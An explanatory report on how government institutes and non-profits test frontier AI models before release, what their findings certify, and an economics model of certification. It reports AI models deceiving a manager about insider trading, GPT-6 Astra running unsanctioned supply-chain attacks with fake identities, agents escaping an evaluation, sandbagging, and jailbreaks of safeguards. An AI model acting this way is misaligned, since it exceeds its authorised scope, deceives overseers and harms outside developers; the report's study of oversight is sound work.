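# Testing of AI models before release by government institutes and outside evaluators: what it certifies

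## Who tests AI models before release, and what a certificate is

In pre-deployment testing, people outside an AI company test its new model before the public release. Most of the testers work for government institutes or small non-profit organisations. They try to find out whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a computer network or grow a dangerous virus, and whether the company's protections against such uses work. The practice is only a few years old. The earliest evaluation report listed by METR, an American non-profit tester, covers GPT-4 and Claude and dates from March 2023. The British government opened a testing institute that November. By May 2026, five leading developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) had agreements that let a US government centre examine their models before release.

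Outsiders test models because the developer knows far more about its model than anyone who might buy it, regulate it or be harmed by it. The company has the training records, the results of its own tests and the logs of what went wrong. A hospital can try out a model, but a few weeks of ordinary use will reveal little about a fault that appears rarely, or only when somebody looks for it. Published test results are of limited help. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, and that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. They add that careless developers can make much the same claims as careful ones while spending less, so the market tends to favour the careless (economists call this adverse selection). Some of the co-authors work at METR and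 at Apollo Research, another tester, so the case for more outside checking comes partly from people who would do the checking.

A certification intermediary is a third party that examines a product whose quality buyers cannot see and reports on it to them. Financial auditors do this for company accounts, and testing laboratories do it for consumer goods. AI testers clearly examine models, but it is less clear whether they report to buyers, because much of what they find goes to the developer or stays inside a government.

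### Evaluation, audit, assurance, certificate

People use these four words loosely, which causes much of the confusion about what "tested by" means. Suppose a tester sets a model 100 hacking exercises and the model solves 40. That score is the result of an evaluation, a word Brundage and colleagues use for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. The score alone doesn't establish whether 40 is too many.

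That requires a criterion. For example, the developer might have promised extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 30. Safeguards are measures that limit what users can get out of a model, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. An audit then checks whether the promised safeguards exist and work, usually by going through company records as well as testing the model.

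Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit justifies. An auditor who relied mostly on the company's statements should claim less of it than one who checked the evidence herself. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference explicit. At level 1, auditors rely on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1 and think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

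A certificate is a public verdict that a product meets a standard. It is the only one of the four that a buyer can use without understanding the test. It requires a written standard and someone willing to state, under their own name, whether the product meets it.

### The testers

The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023, as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its mission, according to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. DSIT argued in the same document that governments have to run some tests themselves, because tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge. It also complained that nobody outside the companies could verify the results of the companies' own tests. The institute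 examines chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, models that act on their own, and safeguards. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model and chose among them by estimated risk, based on clues such as the computing power used in training. A model may therefore lack a British test only because the institute did not pick it. The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

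The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. By November 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and is also supposed to guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S.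 Center for AI Safety*, reported that the centre was allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, that it had no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research.

METR, formerly ARC Evals, focuses on what models can do without a person guiding each step. It lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026. It marks 12 as partnerships with a developer and three, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, as done without company involvement. "Partnership" means that the developer took part, but METR may not have finished its evaluation before the release. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models.

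Apollo Research studies whether models deceive the people they work for. For the Bletchley summit, it built a simulated stock-trading firm and put a language model in charge of the portfolio. It told the model that insider trading was illegal, then had a "colleague" pass it an inside tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied about it to its manager. The AI Safety Institute, which showed the demonstration at the summit, warned that a single example doesn't show how likely such behaviour is in real use. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tests whether models could help people cause or worsen a disease outbreak.

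### What the agreements oblige anyone to do

Nearly all of this testing depends on the developers' consent. In Britain, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed before the Bletchley summit to give the AI Security Institute access to their latest models ahead of release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* describes these commitments as voluntary. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also calls its continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

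The first American agreements date from August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), they set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies.

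CAISI filled part of the second gap on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow for evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* names the earlier partners as Anthropic and OpenAI.

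The announcement contains hardly any duties. NIST wrote that the agreements "enable" government evaluation and support "voluntary product improvements". The announcement doesn't mention any duty on a developer to submit a particular model, hold back a release until CAISI has finished, or fix what CAISI finds. It also doesn't mention any duty on CAISI to test every model it receives or make the results public. The contracts may be stricter, but a buyer who reads only the announcement has no grounds for assuming so.

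The same announcement is the source of the often-cited figure that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST added that some of them covered state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The count directly follows a sentence about both pre-release and post-release work, so it does not show that CAISI checked 40 models before launch.

A second American route opened in June 2026, when President Trump issued the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose skill at cyberattacks passes a threshold. Access would last for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which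 may be well before public release. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, and NIST, the parent of CAISI, has only a consulting role. The order specifies that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The White House finalised the framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

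Non-profit testers have only contracts to rely on. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who share non-public information usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

### One test from start to finish

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives the fullest account of how a test runs. The description below relies on it, and other testers' methods will differ in the details.

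Testing begins with an agreement. At this stage the developer decides whether to have the model tested, by whom and on what terms. The institute does much of its work before it sees the model. It writes down the tasks, the scoring rules and the comparison scores from humans or older models, and drafts a report with the kinds of headline claim it expects to make. It compares this to preregistration, the scientific practice of fixing the analysis before collecting the data. It prepares this way partly to save time later and partly to leave less room for improvising under pressure.

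The developer then opens access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one moment in its training. The developer picks the checkpoint and the date. If training continues afterwards, the public gets a slightly different model. The institute has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models that resemble the final one, but it lists how similar they need to be as an unsolved problem.

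The developer also decides how much access the tester gets. With black-box access, the tester can send inputs and see outputs, much as a customer does. With white-box access, the tester can also examine or alter the model's internal values, the billions of numbers set during training. Between these two levels, the developer may let the tester read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer and that developers often hide from users. The developer may also let the tester fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) through the developer's own servers, or supply a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

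The British institute wants a helpful-only version of the model as well as the one meant for release. It also wants to be able to fine-tune the model and switch its safeguards on and off. It needs the helpful-only version to find out what a criminal could do if the safeguards failed, and the release version to find out how hard it is to make them fail. A tester who has only the release version and gets a refusal cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or is withholding it. NIST reports that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which leaves unclear how often they do not.

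Testers next try to get the model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. A model that fails a task when asked plainly may manage it with better instructions, a web browser or some extra training. Testers reword prompts, adjust settings, fine-tune, try to break the safeguards and build software around the model that lets it use tools or check its own answers. They have to keep the tasks they practise on separate from the tasks they score, or the scores will be too high. Underestimating the model is the more worrying error. The AI Security Institute concedes that it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much ability as a well-motivated attacker would. A model that scores poorly may therefore be capable of more than the testers managed to draw out. Developers can also choose to help by sharing the techniques that worked for them and the results of their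 internal tests.

The institute's tests come in tiers. The first uses automated question sets, and a second language model marks the answers against a rubric written by experts. This takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If something looks alarming, the institute moves on to one or two weeks of more manual work, with elicitation tailored to the model and some probing by specialists. The top tier takes several weeks and may include an uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search. Another common format, for models that act on their own, is the "capture the flag" exercise, where the model has to find a hidden token in a target computer system. The institute calls the tiers an ideal that it is working towards, and it acknowledges that a false negative in the first tier can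 stop anyone from running the most intensive tier.

Scores alone can mislead, so testers also read transcripts, the full record of what the model wrote and did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of a model that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking might find nothing wrong, even though the transcript shows a serious mistake along the way.

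The tester then reports to the developer, ideally while there is still time to make changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies be able to correct factual errors in a draft but not sway its conclusions. At present, they write, developers can substantially influence when such assessments happen, what they cover and what is made public. Most buyers see only a passage about the testing in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the developer chooses how much of the tester's report to include.

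The release comes last, and the developer also makes that decision. Outside tests do sometimes change the product. Brundage and colleagues cite safety issues that the British and American institutes found and developers dealt with before launch.

### Pass or fail

None of these bodies issues a pass or a fail. In Britain, DSIT ruled out designating any system as "safe" in the institute's founding paper. The AI Safety Institute repeated this three months later, adding that it does not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback to developers and is not responsible for their release decisions. The AI Security Institute's reason is that the science is "too nascent" for evaluations to work as certification. More basically, a certificate needs a standard, and the institute was still working out which test results should count as crossing a line.

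METR says it evaluates models to understand what they can do and to try out ways for third parties to test them. CAISI's agreements provide for measurement and feedback, as far as NIST has described them. The US government can act against a model by other means. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The Service treats this as a separate approach from the voluntary framework.

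The nearest thing to an official verdict is the NSA's designation of a covered frontier model. Unlike a certificate, it marks a model as capable enough at cyberattacks to deserve a closer look. Falling below the threshold does not mean a model has met a safety standard, since the benchmark covers only cyber abilities. The benchmark is classified, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake.

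## What developers, testers and critics say the testing shows

No tester issues a pass or a fail, so people interpret "tested by" differently. Developers and the governments that fund the institutes treat outside testing as real assurance. Several testers describe the same work as research and decline to call it an audit. Critics argue that it mostly gives developers unearned credibility. The three groups rarely dispute the test results, and they sometimes cite the same test to support opposite conclusions.

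### The case for real assurance

OpenAI makes the developers' case most fully in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which argues that outside assessments "validate safety claims, protect against blind spots, and increase transparency". A team that designs the tests for a model it trained can easily miss problems it did not anticipate, and OpenAI presents outside testers as a protection against this "self-confirmation". The company has worked with them in three ways since GPT-4.

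In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to an unreleased model. For GPT-5, such teams tested whether the model could work alone for long stretches, whether it schemed or deceived its overseers, whether its laboratory plans were feasible, and how well it could hack. OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints and some of its own results. Teams in cybersecurity and biology got versions with and without safety measures, and several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the text of its reasoning. OpenAI argues that this access matters because a model may sandbag, or deliberately do badly when it detects a test, and sometimes testers can only discover this by reading the chain of thought.

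In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiment and outsiders criticise it. OpenAI used this method for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. The company wanted to know whether someone malicious could retrain the model to give dangerous help with biology or hacking. This took large training runs, which few organisations outside the big developers can carry out. Over several weeks, reviewers studied OpenAI's procedure and results and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some, recorded which, and explained why it rejected the rest. Such reviewers can catch a badly designed experiment, but they depend on the developer for the data.

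To test GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, OpenAI also had biology experts work directly with a helpful-only model. The experts made up their own scenarios, worked through them from beginning to end, and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. These scores are informed opinions, and an uplift study with actual novices would be stronger evidence.

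According to the same document, testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and it says that payment never depends on the result.

Governments also say that some tests need secret knowledge which developers lack, an argument DSIT made when it founded the British institute. Narayan, the British AI minister, said in October 2026 that his scientists were testing the newest models "to identify risks early, to test robust safeguards, to help keep people safe". He was speaking after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation,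 but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any such arrangement is.

The main evidence for this view is that testers find flaws. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before deployment. Their source is the annual report of DSIT, the institute's parent department, which has an interest in reporting a high number. The total also doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many the developers fixed. Individual cases are more informative, and two are fairly well documented.

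OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. CAISI's team had early access to the product, which helped it understand how the system was built, and then attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that were new to OpenAI. The team first thought the product's design made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found that they were dangerous when combined with a method for hijacking AI agents. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where that person had logged in. The full attack worked about half the time.

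The case strongly supports the claim about skills. CAISI needed people who understood ordinary computer security and people who understood AI agents, and it had both. OpenAI counts quick repair of such vulnerabilities among the benefits of the collaboration. The case is a weaker argument for testing before release, because CAISI had early access but found these flaws only after customers had the product.

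The other case concerns GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The AI Security Institute tested the model's safeguards as well as its hacking skills. With six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards for a whole range of forbidden requests. OpenAI says it dealt with the problem before release, and that its own campaigns with outside attackers confirmed that the launched version blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test whether the final configuration worked.

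Defenders of the system also point out that a developer takes a risk by letting in outsiders, who may find something embarrassing and publish it. A company with much to hide therefore has a reason to keep them out, so buyers may be able to infer that a company that lets them in has less to hide. Whether buyers can infer this depends on conditions that economists have studied in other markets. OpenAI did get an embarrassing result in the autumn of 2026.

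### What the British institute found in GPT-6 Astra

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. On 28 September, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. In a supply-chain attack, someone targets a program's users by tampering with software the program relies on.

The institute gave GPT-6 Astra a security task in simulated computer environments, with no access to real networks or code repositories, and watched whether it attacked anyone outside the task. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 never completed one, but Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* notes that it had a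 smaller set of tests.

Nobody had asked for these attacks. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It often mentioned the task's limits in its reasoning text and went beyond them anyway. It also often requested permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even in runs where it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

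When the institute rewrote the task instructions to say that anything not listed was out of bounds, the attacks became much rarer but did not stop, Financial Express reports. A company that writes very careful instructions would therefore face less of this behaviour than the headline figure suggests.

OpenAI had described the same model differently. The summary of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". The company had test results to support this. In one test, it gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding test equipment, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. In another, it recorded whether the model looked for a way round a warning or an access error. In a third, it checked whether the model would try to get a command through after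 a second AI model had refused to allow it.

| What the model did | Who ran the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed a supply-chain attack outside its task | AI Security Institute | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Mounted a substantial attack on the planted prize | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access error | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get round the second model's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |

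OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. So Astra behaved better than Sol on each of these OpenAI tests, but on the British test it completed an attack more than four times as often as Sol did.

Both sets of results can be right because they come from different situations. OpenAI wrote the planted-prize test after an incident in July 2026, when its agents escaped an internal hacking evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. It says it did not build training exercises to match the test, but that its training penalises cheating in general. A less charitable reading is that training removed only the kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI had already seen. The figures fit that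 reading but don't prove it. In a passage it expanded six days after launch, OpenAI cautions that a model that shows no failures in these tests may still fail in other settings.

According to Socket, OpenAI's system card did disclose the simulated supply-chain attacks that outside testers had found. But the seven-point summary at the top leaves them out, so a buyer who read only that far would have been reassured. The institute made the attacks the headline of its own publication, 25 days after the launch.

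The institute concluded only that it was "possible" the model would attempt the same outside a simulation. It considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result. The tests also ran with Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters designed to block this sort of activity in the public product, switched off. The institute drew on earlier incidents to design the test, and it called detecting failures that no earlier model had shown an urgent and open problem.

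This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the assurance view. A government tester checked an area that the developer's headline tests had not covered, found something bad, and told the public. It is less clear what the public could do with the information, since OpenAI had already released the model.

### Testers who decline the title of auditor

METR has firmly objected to the word "audit". After its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, some people thought it was an auditor of the big developers, or was becoming one. METR replied that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations.

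It gave three reasons, which concern the arrangement more than METR's competence. METR did all the work under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would influence the decision to release. METR also lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs.

OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 supports the last point. The testers, then part of the Alignment Research Center, received several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune them. They never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that the testers would have to examine the final model and do their own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge its risky abilities, so "tested by" did not mean that anyone had made that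 judgement.

METR's clarification is about its 2023 pilots, and it has since worked with developers on many more evaluations. But it has a reason for modesty however good any one contract is. Its priority is to develop the science of evaluation, and it wants to produce methods that a government, a company or another non-profit could use, so it can learn a great deal from a test that would be useless as a certificate.

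The British government took a similar position from the start, when it ruled out labelling any system "safe". Some press coverage has made this clear. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, for example, reports that the institute, unlike a regulator, does not approve or ban models. The institute also publishes its results more like a research body than a certifier. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes results for 22 models, all of them vulnerable to jailbreaks, with more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts. These results show that safeguards were weak in general at the time, but they don't help a buyer choose between two products because the models are anonymous.

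An evaluation can reveal a lot about a model without giving a verdict on the product, as a test from December 2026 shows. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional research company. Unlike earlier exercises of this kind, it contained no deliberately planted way in. The institute expected no model released in 2026 to break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra was slower but also succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

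Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats, which take up much of its report. The test was easier than a real attack would be because no human defenders were watching the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. But the institute regards its figures as a minimum, because better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human directing it might have improved the results. The models' safeguards were also disabled, so the institute did not test the product as customers get it.

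These caveats don't give a yes-or-no verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still found the result useful. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he told British organisations to reconsider their risks. The centre advised them to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date. People who defend networks need to know what attackers may soon be able to do, and they can learn that from a capability test whether or not any particular model is safe to buy.

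The research view seems accurate as a description of what testers do. Its weakness is that testers cannot control how others use their names, especially in a developer's system card.

### The charge of borrowed credibility

Zach Stein-Perlman made an early version of this charge in 2024 on his blog AI Lab Watch. He went through the public record and concluded that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. Many people who worked on AI safety had believed instead that METR had continuing relationships with the big developers and saw their models before release.

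He also found only one recent case in which a developer had let an outside evaluator test a model before release. Google DeepMind had shared Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including the British institute, but the testers got versions with the safety training left in and could not fine-tune them. He listed current practice at Anthropic and OpenAI as "nothing". OpenAI had written in February 2023 that independent audits before release were important and had promised to say more later that year. As far as he could tell, it had added only that it shared GPT-4 with METR.

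AI Lab Watch held that external red-teaming, in which invited experts try to provoke bad behaviour, was no substitute for testing by an evaluation team, even if developers had done plenty of it. Stein-Perlman roughly estimated that a red-teamer spends about 10 hours trying whatever comes to mind, while an evaluation team brings standardised tests that took about 10,000 hours to develop. He also argued that testers need more access than customers. If testers who can fine-tune a model and use it without filters still can't get it to do something dangerous, ordinary users probably can't either. If testers fail with only the access users have, that is much weaker evidence, because there are many more users and they have more time.

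His list is out of date now that the leading developers have agreements with government testers. The criticism that lasted is that readers assumed from two pilots that METR had an oversight role it did not have. METR was uneasy about this too. It later explained that it had published its clarification partly because it did not want to "safety-wash" the companies by accident, by which it meant leading people to believe that it officially oversaw all the developers and would warn everyone if something alarming happened.

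By April 2026, critics could no longer say that developers refused to let testers in, and their criticism changed. In Transformer, Shakeel Hashim wrote about the test of GPT-5.5, which the institute had found to be the most capable model it had seen on individual hacking tasks. OpenAI released a version of it to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous uses. The institute had broken those safeguards in six hours and could not check the repaired version. The public had only OpenAI's assurance that the repair worked, which Hashim described as a private company "grading its own homework".

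Supporters can cite this case as a success because the institute detected a serious flaw. Hashim accepts the same facts but cares about whether anyone independent confirmed the repair. He argues that testing is limited as long as testers can't confirm repairs and developers have no duty to listen to them. He also objects that the developer alone makes the final decision, and that outside testing can make the decision look more independent than it is. He does not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. He allows that the new safeguards might be robust, notes that OpenAI also monitors users and bans accounts, and calls it "laudable" that companies let testers in at all.

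OpenAI said that outsiders helped confirm the repair through its own red-teaming campaigns. Their participation should count as some evidence that the repair worked, but OpenAI organised the campaigns and reported the outcome, so readers have to trust it about both.

Testers themselves sometimes include remarks in their reports that a reader could mistake for findings about safety. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports Irregular's measurements of the model's hacking abilities. It also acknowledges OpenAI's "commitment to testing and security", which it says was reflected in how deep an evaluation Irregular could carry out. Thanking a partner for good access is ordinary courtesy and gives no reason to doubt the measurements.

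It is hard to say how much unearned credibility the testing creates. Critics have good evidence that people misread METR's role in 2023 and 2024, and that the institute did not verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5. Neither case shows how many buyers or legislators trusted a model more because the institute's name appeared beside it.

### Whether a full audit was possible

One reply to the critics is that developers could not have obtained a proper audit even if they had wanted one. An Anthropic employee made this argument in an online discussion of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to a model's abilities. He knew of no third party that could then carry out a strong audit, and cited METR's own clarification as evidence. For the time being, he wrote, a third-party audit seemed to him "a fabricated option rather than lack of ambition". Anthropic had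 committed to seeking outside experts' feedback on its reports about capabilities and safeguards, and was funding new evaluators.

Another participant objected that he had misread the clarification. METR had complained about secrecy and poor access, and had said it was excited to do more. Anthropic could promise METR its models before release, give it better access and let it publish. Some audits, such as an audit of the company's security, don't require testing a model.

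In its reply, METR conceded part of the Anthropic argument. It had limited staff and could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice for all the top developers, which it admitted was annoying for them. It also did not want to dominate the field so much that others would stay out. But it considered the companies' willingness to share access and information a bigger constraint than its own capacity or expertise. It thought it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic was eager for outside oversight and just had nobody to ask.

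METR supported this by listing work that would take it little effort. It could review a company's draft safety policy or test protocol, go through a checklist of good practice, or place one of its employees inside the company as an observer, a role now called an embedded evaluator. None of these requires a large technical team, so a shortage of testers does not explain why companies had not arranged them. METR added that if a developer signed a formal agreement and METR then lacked the staff for a particular test, the two would probably say publicly that the developer had done its part.

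The Anthropic employee was right that METR could not have audited every leading developer at the time, and Brundage and colleagues still regarded the higher assurance levels as out of reach in 2026. But METR's answer matters more for judging developers, because it named easy steps that needed only their consent. The shortage of auditors and the lack of guaranteed access also affect each other. An organisation is unlikely to hire many auditors while companies can refuse them entry, and a company can always cite the shortage of auditors as a reason not to commit itself.

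### Where the views part

The disagreement is partly about how long testers have, which tests are run and what can be published. Six hours were enough to break the safeguards of GPT-5.5, but finding no weakness is informative only after a much longer search. The choice of tests also has a large influence on the result, since Astra looked safer than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests and more dangerous in the institute's. METR could not disclose what it found in its first pilots, and OpenAI still approves what its contracted testers publish.

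The remaining two are about power. Testers depend on developers for access and sometimes for money, and people disagree about whether they can report bad results as freely as good ones. If the present arrangements certify little, it is also unclear whether placing evaluators inside the companies or legally requiring developers to submit models would certify more.

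## What the economics of certification predicts

Simple arithmetic shows how much a buyer can conclude from the words "tested by" when testers have limited time, scope and freedom to publish. Economists have also studied what certifiers and sellers choose to reveal when each has something to gain, mostly in credit ratings, company accounts and consumer products. Their theories only partly fit AI testing, because most of these testers charge no fee and none sells a grade, but the theories still help identify which parts of the arrangement deserve suspicion.

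### A worked example

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new AI models have a serious flaw, that no model has more than one, and that testers never raise a false alarm. All numbers in this example are invented. A buyer who knows nothing else about a particular model should put the chance that it has a serious flaw at 20%.

In a generous case, testers have plenty of time, look for every kind of serious flaw and publish whatever they find. Their detection probability, the chance that a test finds a flaw if the model has one, is 0.9, so they find 180 of the 200 flawed models and miss 20. Those 20 get a clean result along with the 800 sound models, so a buyer who picks a model with a published clean result has a 20 in 820 chance, or 2.4%, of picking a flawed one.

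If a shorter access window (the time between the testers' first access and their deadline) lowers the detection probability to 0.5, testers find 100 flawed models and miss 100. The clean results then cover 900 models, so the risk that a model with a clean result is flawed is 100 in 900, or 11.1%.

If the scope is narrower and the tests cover only 60% of such flaws, 120 of the 200 flawed models have a flaw that the testers look for. The testers find half of those, or 60, so the overall detection probability is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The other 140 flawed models get a clean result, so the risk that a model with a clean result is flawed is 140 in 940, or 14.9%.

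Finally, suppose half of the bad findings never become public, and developers launch those 30 models unrepaired and describe them as "tested". A buyer can't tell them from the 940 with a clean result. The risk is now 170 in 970, or 17.5%, so the label lowers the buyer's estimate by only 2.5 percentage points.

The same calculation works for other numbers. If π is the prior probability of a flaw, d the probability that testers detect a flaw within their scope, c the share of flaws that the scope covers, and r the share of bad findings that testers or developers publish, then the buyer's remaining risk is π(1 − dcr) / (1 − πdcr). Because d, c and r are multiplied together, a big improvement in one may reduce the risk only slightly. If testers had unlimited time and found every flaw within their scope, but the scope stayed as narrow and the findings as secret as before, the risk would fall only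 from 17.5% to 14.9%.

The formula probably makes real tests look better than they are, because it treats the unpublished findings as a random half, whereas a developer has most reason to hold back the worst ones. A more basic problem is that a buyer can't learn the value of d, c or r from the words "tested by".

### Repair and certificate

The last step of the example assumed that developers did not fix the flaws. If they fix every flaw that testers find, 60 of the 200 flawed models become sound, and 140 of the 1,000 tested models, or 14%, keep their flaw. That figure is the same whether or not anyone publishes the test results, so the testing benefits even people who never heard of it. But all 1,000 models now carry the same label, so a buyer can't use it to tell which of two models is safer.

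Testing a model before release can help the developer repair it, or it can serve as a certificate that informs buyers. Both uses depend on what the tests cover and how well they detect flaws, but only a certificate depends directly on publication. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which was mainly useful for repair. The AI Security Institute's report on GPT-6 Astra came out after the launch and was mainly useful as information.

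If developers repaired every flaw that testers found and testers published every result, the 60 models in the example that had a flaw detected would all be sound, while 14.9% of the models with a clean record would still be flawed. A buyer should then prefer a model in which testers had found a flaw.

That preference would be risky in practice, because a model with one serious flaw may well have others, and a repair can fail. If one repair in three fails, 160 of the 1,000 models still have a flaw, instead of 140.

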